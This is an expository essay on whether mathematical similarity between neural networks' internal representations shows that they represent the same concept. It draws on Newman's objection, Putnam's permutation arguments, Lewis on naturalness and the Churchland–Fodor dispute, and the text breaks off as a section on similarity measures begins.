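# Does shared mathematical structure show that two neural networks represent the same concept?

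## Structure, meaning and the difference between them

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside artificial neural networks to explain how they produce their outputs. They often find mathematical similarities between two networks. For example, the internal states of both may lie in the same shape, or both may combine those states by the same algebra. Many take such a similarity as evidence that the two networks have learned the same concept. Whether the evidence supports that conclusion depends on how the mathematical form of an internal state relates to its meaning, a question that philosophers of mind and of computing faced decades before anyone could compare large networks.

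### Activation spaces, features and circuits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes a neural network as a collection of nodes joined by weighted connections. Each node holds a number, called its activation. To compute a node's activation, the network multiplies the activation of each node that feeds into it by the weight on their connection, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Most networks arrange their nodes in layers, and an input passes through one layer after another.

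The state of a 128-node layer on a given input is a list of 128 numbers, or a point in a space of 128 dimensions. This vector space, whose points are the layer's possible activity patterns, is called its activation space. It has a geometry, so different inputs can produce states that lie near each other, in the same direction from the origin, or on a common circle.

A linear map is a function f between vector spaces that preserves addition and scaling, so that f(ax + by) = a·f(x) + b·f(y). Rotations, reflections and uniform stretches about the origin are linear maps, and each can be specified by a grid of numbers called a matrix. The weighted sums inside a network are also linear maps. A linear probe, the simplest tool for reading a network, is a linear map apart from an added constant. To make one, a researcher fits a matrix that turns activations into labels. In *A Unifying Perspective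 on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained linear probes to recover the subject, verb and object of a sentence from a language model's internal state.

A feature is a direction or low-dimensional region of activation space that varies with some property of the input. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable step of computation, such as the weights that combine two features into another. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the literature sometimes uses "feature" for something inside the model, such as a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes two early and influential works on circuits and features to show that single papers use the word both ways. Philosophers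 call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and what it is about the content. A feature, as defined here, is a vehicle, and what it represents is a separate question.

### One table with several readings

A formal structure is a set of elements with relations or operations on them, whatever the elements stand for. One example is the numbers 0 to 11 with addition modulo 12, where, as on a clock face, 12 is subtracted from any sum of 12 or more, so 7 + 6 gives 1. This structure is a finite group, meaning a finite set with an associative rule for combining any two of its elements, an element that changes nothing, and a way of undoing every combination. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) notes that a table of all the combinations records the rule of such a group in full. Here the table's 12 × 12 = 144 entries specify the whole structure.

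Now give the numbers something to stand for.

| Number | Month | Pitch | Remainder modulo 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | January | C | 1 |
| 1 | February | C sharp | 2 |
| 2 | March | D | 4 |
| 3 | April | D sharp | 8 |
| 4 | May | E | 3 |
| 5 | June | F | 6 |
| 6 | July | F sharp | 12 |
| 7 | August | G | 11 |
| 8 | September | G sharp | 9 |
| 9 | October | A | 5 |
| 10 | November | A sharp | 10 |
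| 11 | December | B | 7 |

August plus six months is February. G plus six semitones is C sharp, provided that all the Cs on a piano count as one pitch, all the C sharps as another, and so on. Both sentences express the same row of the addition table, 7 + 6 = 1. (Nothing hangs on starting from 0, so long as the numbering is the same in both cases. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, who study how a real language model answers this very question about August, count January as 1.)

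An interpreted structure is a formal structure together with an assignment of its elements and relations to things in some domain. In the calendar reading, the number before the plus sign stands for a month and the number after it stands for a count of months. In the musical reading, they stand for a pitch and a count of semitones. The two interpreted structures differ in content, which is what a representation is about. Because of this difference, a calendar reform that added a thirteenth month after December would make the sentence about August false but leave the sentence about G true.

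What the two readings share is an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching of two structures that preserves all their relations. Match January with C, February with C sharp and so on down the table, and every true statement about adding months turns into a true statement about adding semitones. (A structure may also match itself in more than one way, and mathematicians call a match of that sort an automorphism.)

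An isomorphism may not be obvious. The last column of the table lists the remainders when powers of 2 are divided by 13. Adding the numbers on the left corresponds to multiplying these remainders, because 2ᵃ × 2ᵇ = 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ. For example, the sum 7 + 6 = 1 corresponds to 11 × 12 = 132, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 13, and 2 is the entry beside 1, February and C sharp.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) noted this correspondence in *Grokking*, a study in which they trained small networks to fill in the gaps in such tables. They observed that, for any prime p, addition modulo p − 1 and multiplication of non-zero remainders modulo p are the same problem with the symbols renamed, so a network that receives the elements as unrelated symbols cannot distinguish them. Consistent with this, their networks needed about the same amount of training data for modular subtraction as for modular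 division. This supports the point only loosely, because both tables used the prime 97 and so differed slightly in size.

### The months network and the pitches network

Suppose someone trains one network on the months and another on the pitches, using the method of these experiments. Power and colleagues gave their networks "discrete symbols with no internal structure", so a network could learn about an element only from the equations containing it. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes how each element is encoded as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the element's index. August and G are then the same list of twelve numbers, with the 1 at position 7 (counting from 0). Neither network receives any information about the spelling of "August", the weather in August or the sound of a G.

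The training set might hold about 58 of the table's 144 entries, or 40 per cent, the share used in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*. The remaining entries serve as the test. They are new combinations of elements seen in training, so a network that passes has learned the rule.

If both experimenters number their tokens as in the table above, their data files contain the same lists of numbers. Only chance can then make their training runs differ. A network starts with random weights, and in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) the vectors that stand for the symbols also start out random and change during training. But a computer generates its "random" numbers from a seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers. Suppose the two experimenters use the same program with the same seed, so that their networks start with the same weights and train on the same entries in the same order.

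Each step of training replaces the current weights w by w − η∇L(w), where L measures the error on the current batch of examples, ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. Practical optimisers use more elaborate formulas, but these too depend only on the weights, the data and the record of earlier steps. If the two networks have equal weights before a step and see equal batches, they have equal weights after it. Since they start with equal weights, they also finish with equal weights, identical in every digit as long as the hardware carries out its arithmetic in a fixed order.

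Their activation spaces also agree. Power and colleagues plotted what their networks had learned from modular arithmetic and saw that the symbols tended to fall on circles or cylinders. In the simplest case, element k would sit on a circle at an angle of 30k degrees, at the point (cos 30k°, sin 30k°). Adding six is then a half turn, a linear map that multiplies both coordinates by −1, and the weights that perform it are a circuit. The half turn takes August, at 210 degrees, to February, at 30 degrees, and it takes G to C sharp.

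The first coordinate is highest for element 0, a little lower for 1 and 11, and lowest for 6. In the months network, a researcher would see a feature that peaks in January, stays high in December and February, and is lowest in July. "Winter" would be a reasonable label, at least in the northern hemisphere. That label would not fit the pitches network, where the same direction, produced by the same weights, peaks at C and stays high for the two neighbouring notes.

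Philosophers could disagree about what, if anything, makes the feature in one of these networks about winter, or the network about months. Williams and colleagues list four things that might determine the content of an internal vector: its relation to inputs from the environment, to the model's outputs, to the training examples, or to the model's other representations. The two networks have the same relations among their internal states and the same numerical inputs and outputs. They differ in where the numbers came from, since one experimenter copied them from a calendar and the other from a keyboard. They may also differ in use, if one ends up in a scheduling program and the other in a synthesiser. One philosopher could hold that these differences give the networks different contents. Another could hold that both networks represent numbers modulo 12, and that only the experimenters connect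 those numbers with months or notes. A third could deny that a network this small represents anything.

### Three things that "the same" can mean

When researchers report that two networks learned the same thing, they may be claiming any of the following:

- The networks have the same formal structure. Some set of internal states in one, with the operations that the network performs on them, is isomorphic to such a set in the other.
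- The networks run the same algorithm. The same sequence of steps leads from input to output.
- The networks represent the same concept. Corresponding states have the same content.

Two networks can learn the same structure without using the same algorithm. One might store all 144 entries in a lookup table while another computes them by rotating a circle, and both would give the same answers. The months network and the pitches network share both structure and algorithm. They have the same states, related in the same ways, and they perform the same multiplications in the same order, but whether they represent the same concept is still in question.

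*On the Relation of Computing to the World* (Rapaport, 2015) retells a thought experiment that Jerry Fodor published in 1978 on a suggestion by Georges Rey. One computer simulates the Six Day War and another simulates a game of chess, but both happen to pass through identical internal states, step by step. Rapaport asks, "Do we have one algorithm, or two?" and leaves the question open.

He adds a case from Michael Rescorla in which the answer affects whether a machine is right. Two machines run the same short program for finding greatest common divisors, one with numerals in base 10 and the other with numerals in base 13. Given "115" and "20", the first machine prints "5", which is correct. In base 13 those numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so a machine that followed the same steps and printed "5" would be wrong. Rescorla concludes that only the base-10 machine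 executes the program for computing greatest common divisors, although in a narrow sense both machines execute the same program.

These cases reflect a disagreement about whether computation depends on meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people who model the mind with neural networks accept that it does not, and that a symbol's formal properties determine what happens to it, whatever its interpretation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind* describes rival accounts that individuate a system's computational states by what they represent. On such a semantic account, nobody could establish that two networks run the same algorithm without first settling what their states represent, so the shared algorithm could not be evidence of shared content. Inferring a shared concept from a shared algorithm therefore requires defining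 "algorithm" narrowly, as a sequence of steps described without regard to what the elements stand for.

Interpretability researchers Zhang and McCoy draw a similar distinction between the concepts a model encodes and the geometry that encodes them. To study the geometry, they chose material whose content they could be reasonably sure of in advance, such as digit sequences of fixed length and sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". Someone who finds an unfamiliar structure in an unfamiliar network can't be as sure what content it encodes.

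### Labels that travel

To find out what the parts of a large model respond to, researchers train an auxiliary network to break the model's activations down into features, write or generate a description of each feature, and check the descriptions. This takes a lot of work and has to be repeated for every new model. If the descriptions could be carried over from one model to another, researchers would only have to do the work once.

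Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, transfer feature labels from one model to another. They start from a "Concept Atlas", a set of labelled features from Google's model Gemma 2 2B, run the same texts through that model and a new one, and fit a map between the two activation spaces. For example, an atlas feature described as "Chess-related terminology and figures" led them to features in several versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that respond to passages about chess. They put the saving at one to two orders of magnitude.

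Their map rests on more than structure. Both models read the same texts, which gives the researchers a way to tie elements of the two networks to the same thing without relying on structure, and they could also look at the passages on which a newly labelled feature was active. Without such evidence, a structural match can mislead, as the months and pitches networks show. Those two networks match perfectly in structure, more closely than any two language models will, but transferring labels by that match would give the label "winter" to a feature for notes near C.

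That mistake would harm nobody. But Puri and colleagues also built a query from atlas features related to secrets and deception, and used it to search for the corresponding features in a Llama model. Williams and colleagues name detecting deceptive behaviour as one of the field's main hopes. If a safety team monitors a feature because of a "deception" label carried over from another model, and the label is wrong for the new model, the team is monitoring something other than deception.

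## Why an isomorphism does not settle what a representation is about

A street map has the same structure as the town it depicts, and Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, defends a theory that explains mental representation by a similar match in structure. A mental state represents an external state of affairs if and only if a structure-preserving function maps the elements of the mental state to elements of that state of affairs. (The function may map two elements to the same one, so it need not be an isomorphism.) The main difficulty for the theory, which Johnson calls the uniqueness problem, is that such functions always exist from a representation to more than one external system. For example, the twelve states of the months network map equally well onto the months and the pitches, so if structure alone determined what the network is about, it would be about both.

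Even a complicated structure can match more than one thing in the world. The mathematician Max Newman showed this in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), while objecting to Bertrand Russell.

### A structure for every collection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell discussed our knowledge of things that nobody perceives. He assumed that different percepts have different causes. If we hear some notes as a series from low to high, then their stimuli must also form a series in some respect, although we cannot know what that respect is like in itself. Russell argued that we can therefore infer the structure of the external world but nothing else about it. Newman compared this to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description.

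By "the same structure" he meant an isomorphism. Take a group of people, draw a dot for each of them, and draw a line between two dots whenever the two people know each other. The people and the dots have the same structure, although knowing someone and being at the other end of a line have nothing else in common. The objection runs as follows:

1. If we know only the structure of the external world, then all our knowledge of it has the form "There is a relation R that gives the world the structure W."
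2. We cannot add anything about what R is, because that would be knowledge of something other than structure.
3. For any structure W and any collection with enough members, there is some relation on the collection that gives it W.
4. The statement in step 1 is therefore true of every collection with enough members, and we learn nothing from it except how many things there are.

Step 3 has a short proof, which Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, sets out in modern terms. Let U be a set with a relation R on it, and let V be any set with at least as many members. Then there is a one-to-one function r from U into V, which means that r sends different members of U to different members of V. Now define a relation R′ on V by carrying R across:

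R′ = {(r(a), r(b)) : (a, b) is in R}.

Because r maps no two members of U to the same member of V, R′ holds between r(a) and r(b) exactly when R holds between a and b. So r is an isomorphism between U and the part of V it reaches. The same construction works for relations among three or more elements, and for any number of relations at once.

For example, we can number the members of a twelve-person jury from 0 to 11 in the order they arrived, and say that two jurors "add up" to a third when their numbers do, modulo 12. Jurors 7 and 6 then add up to juror 1, since 13 is 1 modulo 12. This relation gives the jury the same structure as the months of the year and the notes of the chromatic scale, although the jurors did nothing to create it.

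Newman anticipated the objection that a relation like this "addition" of jurors isn't real. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the objects it holds between, as when someone simply lists the pairs. But he showed that a real relation is easy to find. Suppose four objects are named a, α, β and γ, and we want a relation that links a to each of the others and links no other pair. "Has a name from a different alphabet" does this, and it is more than a list. Similarly, the jurors could wear numbered badges, and the sum of two badge numbers is a real fact about the people wearing them. Russell would have to claim instead that the world's structure comes from an important relation and not a trivial one. Newman answered that we cannot compare the importance of relations if we know only which objects they hold between.

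Newman saw that the problem could be avoided if we know at least one relation directly, such as one event being causally next to another. A claim about the structure that a known relation gives the world is informative. According to Votsis, Russell wrote to Newman that he had been wrong to limit our knowledge to structure. Pashby (2015), in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, is more sympathetic to Russell and argues that he could already avoid the problem because he held that we perceive some relations themselves.

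Interpretability researchers can avoid the problem in the same way, at least for claims about the inside of a network. When Power and colleagues saw the symbols of modular arithmetic fall on circles, the relation was distance in activation space, which anyone can measure. Most sets of twelve points do not lie evenly on a circle, so the finding was informative. The claim that some relation among the twelve states has the structure of a circle would have been uninformative, because it is true even of an untrained network with random weights, as long as its twelve inputs produce twelve different states.

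The objection is stronger when a researcher infers from the circle what it represents. Some relation among the months has the structure she found, but so does some relation among twelve jurors or any other twelve things.

Philosophers sometimes overstate the result, and *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) corrects one such overstatement. A logician writes a theory's Ramsey sentence by replacing its terms for unobservable things with variables and asserting that there are some things, whatever they may be, that fit the resulting description. The terms for observable things keep their meaning, so a Ramsey sentence can be false because of what we observe and does not express only a condition on the number of things. An input shared by two networks is comparable to an observable term. If researchers know that certain states of both networks are responses to the same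 picture, the construction can no longer reassign those states freely.

### The same construction applied to words

Hilary Putnam applied this reasoning to language in *Models and Reality* (1980), where he asked what could give a sentence about sets its intended interpretation. He used the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem. It states that if a theory in ordinary first-order logic has a vocabulary no larger than the set of whole numbers and is true under some interpretation, it is also true under one with no more objects than there are whole numbers. We can prove in set theory that the real numbers outnumber the whole numbers, yet the theorem provides an interpretation of set theory in which the things called real numbers do not outnumber the whole numbers. Putnam argued that unintended interpretations would remain even if we added the rest of science to the theory and required it to agree with every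 measurement anyone will ever make.

His book *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) contains a simpler argument, which needs only a permutation, a one-to-one reshuffling of the objects in the world. An interpretation I assigns each name n an object I(n) and each predicate P a set of objects I(P). The sentence "n is P" is true exactly when I(n) belongs to I(P). For any permutation π, there is a new interpretation on which n refers to π(I(n)) and P applies to exactly the objects to which π sends the members of I(P). Since π is one-to-one, π(I(n)) belongs to the new set exactly when I(n) belonged to the old one, so every sentence of the form "n is P" keeps its truth value. Sentences about relations also keep their truth values if the relations are permuted in the same way, and so do sentences about all or some things, because the objects are the same as before.

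Suppose π swaps a cat called Nana with a cherry and leaves everything else unchanged. On the new interpretation, "Nana" refers to the cherry, and "is a cat" applies to the cherry and to every cat except Nana, so "Nana is a cat" is still true.

This shows only that the sentence keeps its truth value as things actually are. Someone could reply that the two interpretations would come apart if the world were different, for example if all the cats left their mats. Putnam therefore let the new meanings vary with circumstances:

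| Circumstances | "Cat*" applies to | "Mat*" applies to | "A cat* is on a mat*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
| A cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false |

"A cat* is on a mat*" has the same truth value as "A cat is on a mat" in every possible world. Putnam concluded that the truth values of whole sentences, even across all possible worlds, do not determine what their words refer to.

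PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains that Putnam meant the result as a reduction to absurdity of metaphysical realism, the view that the world is a fixed totality of things and that a theory which meets every test could still be false of it. He didn't think that our word "cat" might really refer to cherries. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with having anticipated the argument and points out that it needs little logic. A consistent theory is true of some model, and whatever is true of a model is true of any isomorphic copy, so the theory can be made true of the world if the world contains enough things to make a copy.

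### The external gap and the internal gap

These constructions do not determine which things, or which relations among them, a structure is about. We call this the external gap. The months and pitches networks are one example, and the jury is another.

Knowing which objects are in the domain is not enough to identify the relation between them. Votsis imagines that someone paints a line between every two members of Newman's group who know each other. The relations "is acquainted with" and "has a painted line to" now hold between exactly the same people. Someone who knew who the people were and which pairs were related would still not know whether the relation was acquaintance or having a painted line.

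Even within a known domain, a structure can leave open which element plays which role, a problem we can call the internal gap. Newman described a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers. Its map is a ring of four dots. If the dots have no labels, someone who knows that the map shows these four people and their acquaintances still can't tell which dot is A. There are 24 ways to assign the people to the dots, and 8 of them fit the facts, because the ring looks the same after any of four rotations, with or without a reflection. The internal gap exists exactly when the structure has an automorphism that moves at least one element. An automorphism leaves every relation exactly as it was, whereas Putnam's permutations change what the names refer to and what the predicates apply to at the same time.

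Addition modulo 12 has four automorphisms. An automorphism here is a one-to-one matching f of the numbers 0 to 11 with themselves that preserves addition, so that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) modulo 12. Every number is a sum of 1s, so f(1) determines the rest. If f(1) = k, then f(a) = ka modulo 12. This is one-to-one only if k and 12 have no common factor except 1. Multiplication by 2, for instance, sends both 0 and 6 to 0. The possible values of k are therefore 1, 5, 7 and 11.

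Applied to the pitches, they put the notes in the following orders (♯ stands for "sharp"):

| Multiplier | Pitches assigned to 0, 1, 2, …, 11 | Step from each pitch to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C♯, D, D♯, E, F, F♯, G, G♯, A, A♯, B | up 1 semitone |
| 5 | C, F, A♯, D♯, G♯, C♯, F♯, B, E, A, D, G | up 5 semitones (a fourth) |
| 7 | C, G, D, A, E, B, F♯, C♯, G♯, D♯, A♯, F | up 7 semitones (a fifth) |
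| 11 | C, B, A♯, A, G♯, G, F♯, F, E, D♯, D, C♯ | down 1 semitone |

Multiplication by 1 gives the chromatic circle, the order of the keys on a piano. Multiplication by 7 gives the circle of fifths, which musicians use to arrange keys and chords. The even numbers stay in place, and every odd number swaps with the one opposite it on the circle. Both circles satisfy the same addition table. In the chromatic circle, the row 2 + 3 = 5 means that D plus three semitones is F. In the circle of fifths, 2 is still D, but 3 counts fifths and 5 is B, so the same row means that D plus three fifths is B. This is also correct, since the fifths above D are A, E and B.

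Suppose a researcher extracts this addition table from the pitches network, with the rows and columns unlabelled, and someone tells her that it concerns the pitches, with C as the starting point. She can identify C, because adding it changes nothing, and F sharp, because it is the only other element that gives C when added to itself. But C sharp, F, G and B (the numbers 1, 5, 7 and 11) have exactly the same role in the table, so she cannot tell from the table which is which. In the months network, the corresponding four are February, June, August and December.

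The internal gap also affects comparisons between the two networks. Four isomorphisms map the months to the pitches, one for each automorphism, and each matches August with a different pitch (G, B, C sharp or F). August therefore has no unique corresponding state in the other network until something selects one of the four.

Additional relations can remove symmetries. In the simplest case described earlier, element k sits on a circle at an angle of 30k degrees, so the nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 11. Distances alone leave 24 symmetries, the 12 rotations and 12 reflections of a regular 12-sided polygon. Addition alone leaves four, which are multiplication by 1, 5, 7 and 11. A symmetry of both must preserve neighbours as well as sums, which rules out multiplication by 5 and by 7. Multiplication by 7, for example, sends the neighbours 0 and 1 to 0 and 7, which are far apart. This leaves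 multiplication by 1 and by 11. Multiplication by 11 is a reflection, which makes the pitches run downwards or the months run backwards.

However, distances help to identify the pitches only if the researcher knows what closeness represents. A network could equally well place element k at 210k degrees. Adding pitches would still amount to adding angles, but C would now lie between F and G, and the circle in activation space would be the circle of fifths. A researcher who started from C and assumed that neighbouring points were a semitone apart would mislabel every odd-numbered pitch.

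When the distances between points are unequal, structure alone can be enough to tell every point apart. Suppose a circle is divided into 365 equal parts, with a mark for the first day of each month in an ordinary year. The gaps between marks are the lengths of the months, starting with 31, 28, 31 and 30. Only February's gap measures 28, so any symmetry must keep it in place. Reflecting the circle could reverse that gap, but it would also move December's gap of 31 onto April's gap of 30, so it isn't a symmetry. The only symmetry left is the one that moves nothing, so each mark has a role that no other mark shares.

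A ring road of 365 kilometres could have twelve petrol stations with the same spacing as the months. There is now only one way to match the stations with the months, but the structure still does not determine which of them the marks stand for. A researcher who found this spacing in a language model would be right to suspect a calendar, because few other things that people write about have that pattern, but she would be relying partly on what she knows about the model's training texts. A distinctive structure helps by excluding most of the candidates, but she needs other information to identify the candidates in the first place.

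### Restricting the candidates to natural relations

Lewis accepted the mathematics but denied that every collection of things is an equally good candidate for reference. Most collections are miscellaneous, like his example of the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Others follow real similarities in nature, which makes them more eligible as referents. Eligibility comes in degrees. The silver things are a better class than the metal things, followed by the green things and then the "grue" things (a philosophers' invention, for example things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise). Fundamental physical properties such as mass and charge are the most eligible, and other classes rank lower the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to these properties. On his view, the correct interpretation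 is the one that best combines eligible referents with making the speaker's theory true.

Putnam anticipated such proposals, arguing that any account of what fixes reference, whether it appeals to causes or to natural classes, is itself a theory whose words a permutation can reinterpret. Lewis replied that the referents must actually be eligible, and that it is not enough for the sentence "referents are eligible" to come out true on some interpretation. If some classes are more natural than others, that is so regardless of what anyone's words mean.

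This narrows the external gap by making poor candidates of the jurors' numbering by arrival and almost everything that a random permutation produces. But the months and the pitches both remain candidates. If physics has a shorter definition for one of them, it is probably the pitches, because they are classes of frequencies, while the months depend on how one planet moves and what its calendar-makers decided. Naturalness alone might then favour pitches as the subject of both networks, even the one whose maker copied her data from a calendar. Lewis expected a human speaker's descriptions of causes to help decide such cases, because they are part of the theory that the interpretation has to make true. The months network contains an addition table but no such descriptions.

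The restriction does nothing to close the internal gap, because an automorphism leaves every relation unchanged. All four ways of assigning the pitches use the same relation among the same twelve notes, so none can be rejected for using a less natural relation.

Lewis's reply also assumes that classes are real and that some are natural while others are arbitrary, a substantial claim about the world that van Fraassen (1997) calls "anti-nominalism". J. R. G. Williams (2005) defends the proposal against the charge that Lewis invented it only to escape Putnam's argument, but also argues that it has severe limitations. Lewis himself left room for some indeterminacy. He doubted that rabbits are much more eligible than undetached rabbit parts, which W. V. Quine had famously suggested as a possible meaning for a foreign word.

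### What observation adds

Votsis defends knowledge of structure without appealing to natural classes. He argues that discovering a structure can tell us something even if mathematics guarantees that some relation has it. Arithmetic guarantees that 133 and 123 make 256, but someone who counts a pile of 133 objects and a pile of 123 objects and finds 256 in total has learned something about those objects. Similarly, set theory guarantees every structure that a collection is large enough to have, and observation shows which of them is the structure of the relations we have observed.

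Peter Ainsworth objected that the method of discovery cannot make a trivial result important. Establishing by observation that eggs are eggs would not make the result any more interesting. Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, answer that "eggs are eggs" is true whatever the world is like, whereas the structure an experiment finds depends on the world. Their answer works for networks, as long as the researcher specifies what she measured. For example, twelve activation patterns that form a circle could have formed a cluster or a straight line instead.

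Votsis extends the defence from observed things to unobserved ones by borrowing Russell's assumption that the relations among causes have the same structure as the relations among their effects. He calls the assumption questionable, but says Newman's objection does not apply to it. He also accepts that structure and observation together do not pick out a unique set of relations, and he denies that anything else can. Following Quine, he holds that we can fix the interpretation of one theory only by relying on the words of another, whose interpretation is also open. His defence therefore limits the number of possible interpretations but leaves part of the external gap open, which he thinks realists can accept. It closes the internal gap only where the observed relations have no symmetry.

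Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, explains that the two sides seem to be arguing about different claims because "we know only structure" can be read in two ways. On the first reading, we replace every non-logical term in a theory with "something" and know only that the resulting sentence is true. Our knowledge then amounts to a claim about how many objects there are, as Newman held. On the second reading, we know the structure of the world up to isomorphism. This is far from trivial, because we know how the objects are related, though not which objects they are. On this reading, Newman's objection restates what structural realists already believe.

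A researcher who has mapped the addition circuit of the pitches network has this more substantial kind of knowledge. She knows a great deal about how its twelve states combine. This knowledge requires access to particular relations, which she gets by measuring the network. Lutz's distinction means her result is not trivial, but it narrows neither gap because it leaves open what the objects are.

Bueno and Meier would close the external gap more directly. When scientists present a theory, they state what it is about, such as particles, genes or markets, and whether things of that kind have the structure in question is then no longer trivial. Bueno and Meier accept that this gives up pure structuralism. A physicist can reasonably take this step, because she may decide what her own theory is about. But an interpretability researcher is trying to find out what the network's states are about,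 so if she stipulates that they are about months, she has assumed her conclusion.

### Structure identified in advance

Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, argues that Newman and Putnam misuse the idea of isomorphism. He compares the whole numbers with the positive fractions. In their usual order, there is always another fraction between any two fractions, but there is no whole number between 2 and 3, so the two orders are not isomorphic. Someone could invent a new order for the fractions that copies the order of the whole numbers. That would not show that the original answer was wrong, because the question was about the usual order. In Isaac's view, a claim of isomorphism makes sense only if some structure on both sides is already under discussion, and it deserves belief only if there is a reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces it. The addition of jurors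 fails on both counts. (He gives a similar reply to Putnam's later argument that any physical system carries out any computation.)

His main example is the work of the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who in the late 1950s recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. The anatomy of the eye and its nerves gave them reason to think that these cells preserved some of the structure of the visual scene, but they did not know which features of the scene the cells responded to. Light and dark spots had no effect. Then they pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the screen, and a cell fired. They had found that these cells respond to moving edges at particular orientations. They had to discover a structure that matched the cells' firing among the features of the scene that could affect the cells through the eye, rather than simply define one.

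Isaac thus agrees with Lewis that only some relations count. But while Lewis holds that nature makes certain relations special, Isaac holds that investigators select them through their methods, their instruments and the kinds of model they are prepared to consider. He accepts that these selections are therefore choices, and that apart from them we know only the world's structure.

For the months network, an approach like Isaac's could narrow both gaps. A chain of events leads from the calendar, through the experimenter who gave August the number 7, to the network's input. If this chain matters to content, it is a reason to say that the network represents months rather than pitches. Because the chain starts from August, it also separates August from February, June and December, which addition alone cannot do. But the network's weights contain no trace of the chain, since they would have been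 identical if the same numbers had come from a musical keyboard. A researcher has to learn about the chain from another source, such as the experimenter's notes or the network's response to an input whose meaning she already knows.

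## Comparing activation spaces on shared inputs

If two networks receive the same picture, a researcher knows that the resulting state of each network is a response to that picture. She can repeat this with a thousand pictures and check whether the responses are arranged in the same way in both networks. Most comparisons between networks work like this, and philosophers were already arguing in the 1990s about what such a comparison could establish.

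### The dispute between Churchland and his critics

The philosopher Paul Churchland identified the content of a mental state with its position in a space. In one of his examples, every face we can recognise has a position in a space whose dimensions stand for properties that affect how alike two faces look, such as nose width. He drew three dimensions but thought there were probably at least twenty. On this view, two people's concepts can be similar without being identical, because they can lie at similar positions.

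In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore sum up an objection they had been making to Churchland's theory since 1992. They argue that positions in two spaces can be compared only if the spaces have the same dimensions. Suppose two people agree about Nebraska, except that one also believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, a city the other has never heard of. The first person's space then has a dimension that the other's lacks, and Churchland's theory provides no way to determine how similar their concepts of Nebraska are. Fodor and Lepore also ask what gives the dimensions their meaning. A face's position on the nose-width dimension is informative only if that dimension already represents the width of noses. Explaining what the dimension represents by its position in some further space would start a regress.

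Churchland replied with a method by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, described in a 1998 manuscript and published in 2000. A researcher gives both networks the same items, measures the distance between every two activation patterns within each network, and checks whether items that are far apart in one network are also far apart in the other. Ten items have 45 distances between them whether the layer has three units or thirty, so the method can compare layers of different sizes without matching their dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks on a single categorisation task, varying the number of units in the middle layer and how they encoded the items as numbers, and found that the middle layers arranged the items similarly. Townsend (2023) later extended the method to test several structural theories of representation, including Churchland's.

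Fodor and Lepore answered that Churchland had confused the space in his theory, whose dimensions are properties that someone attributes to things, with a network's activation space, where each dimension is the activity of one unit. Laakso and Cottrell had dealt with systems with different numbers of neurons, but the objection concerned people with different beliefs. To connect the two, Churchland needed to argue that states with corresponding places in two activation spaces also have similar contents, and he had not done so. The view that mental states are brain states would not help him, because it implies at most that brain states of the same kind have the same content. It implies nothing about states that merely correspond.

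They added a counterexample in which two people give rocks the same position on three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. The second person also has a dimension of animacy and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet their concepts of a rock are hardly similar.

This counterexample works against the comparison Churchland described, which involved finding matching shapes in subspaces of the two networks, but not against correlating distances. If the belief about animacy affects the second person's activations, the state for rocks will lie closer to the states for animals than it does in the first person, and the correlation will fall.

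The objection based on the distinction between the two kinds of space is harder to answer. The months and pitches networks have the same activation distances, so Laakso and Cottrell's method would give them a perfect score, but that would not settle whether they represent the same things. Churchland had found a way to compare networks of different sizes, but he had no reason to treat the result as a similarity of content.

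Fodor and Lepore also saw a problem in Churchland's later suggestion that the dimensions get their meaning from causal relations to the world. If red things give the redness dimension its content by causing activity on it, dogs could give the concept of a dog its content in the same way, and positions in the space would have nothing left to explain. The problem applies to Laakso and Cottrell's experiment, because they matched the networks' states by the items that caused them. But a defender of Churchland could reply that the causes and the distances provide different information. A list of shared inputs might show that two networks both respond to a photograph of a wolf, but not that this response is close to the responses to dogs in one network and far from them in the other.

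Finally, Fodor and Lepore doubted that similarity of content could replace sameness of content. Things are always similar in some respect, so it matters which respect is being compared. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like the same landscape without one. The same caution applies to any numerical score of similarity between networks, because two networks may score as similar and still differ in an important respect.

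### Four measures of similarity

Suppose two layers, with p and q units, receive the same n inputs. Their activations form an n × p matrix X and an n × q matrix Y, where row i of each is the layer's response to input i. Subtracting each column's mean centres the data, so that adding a constant to all of a unit's responses makes no difference.

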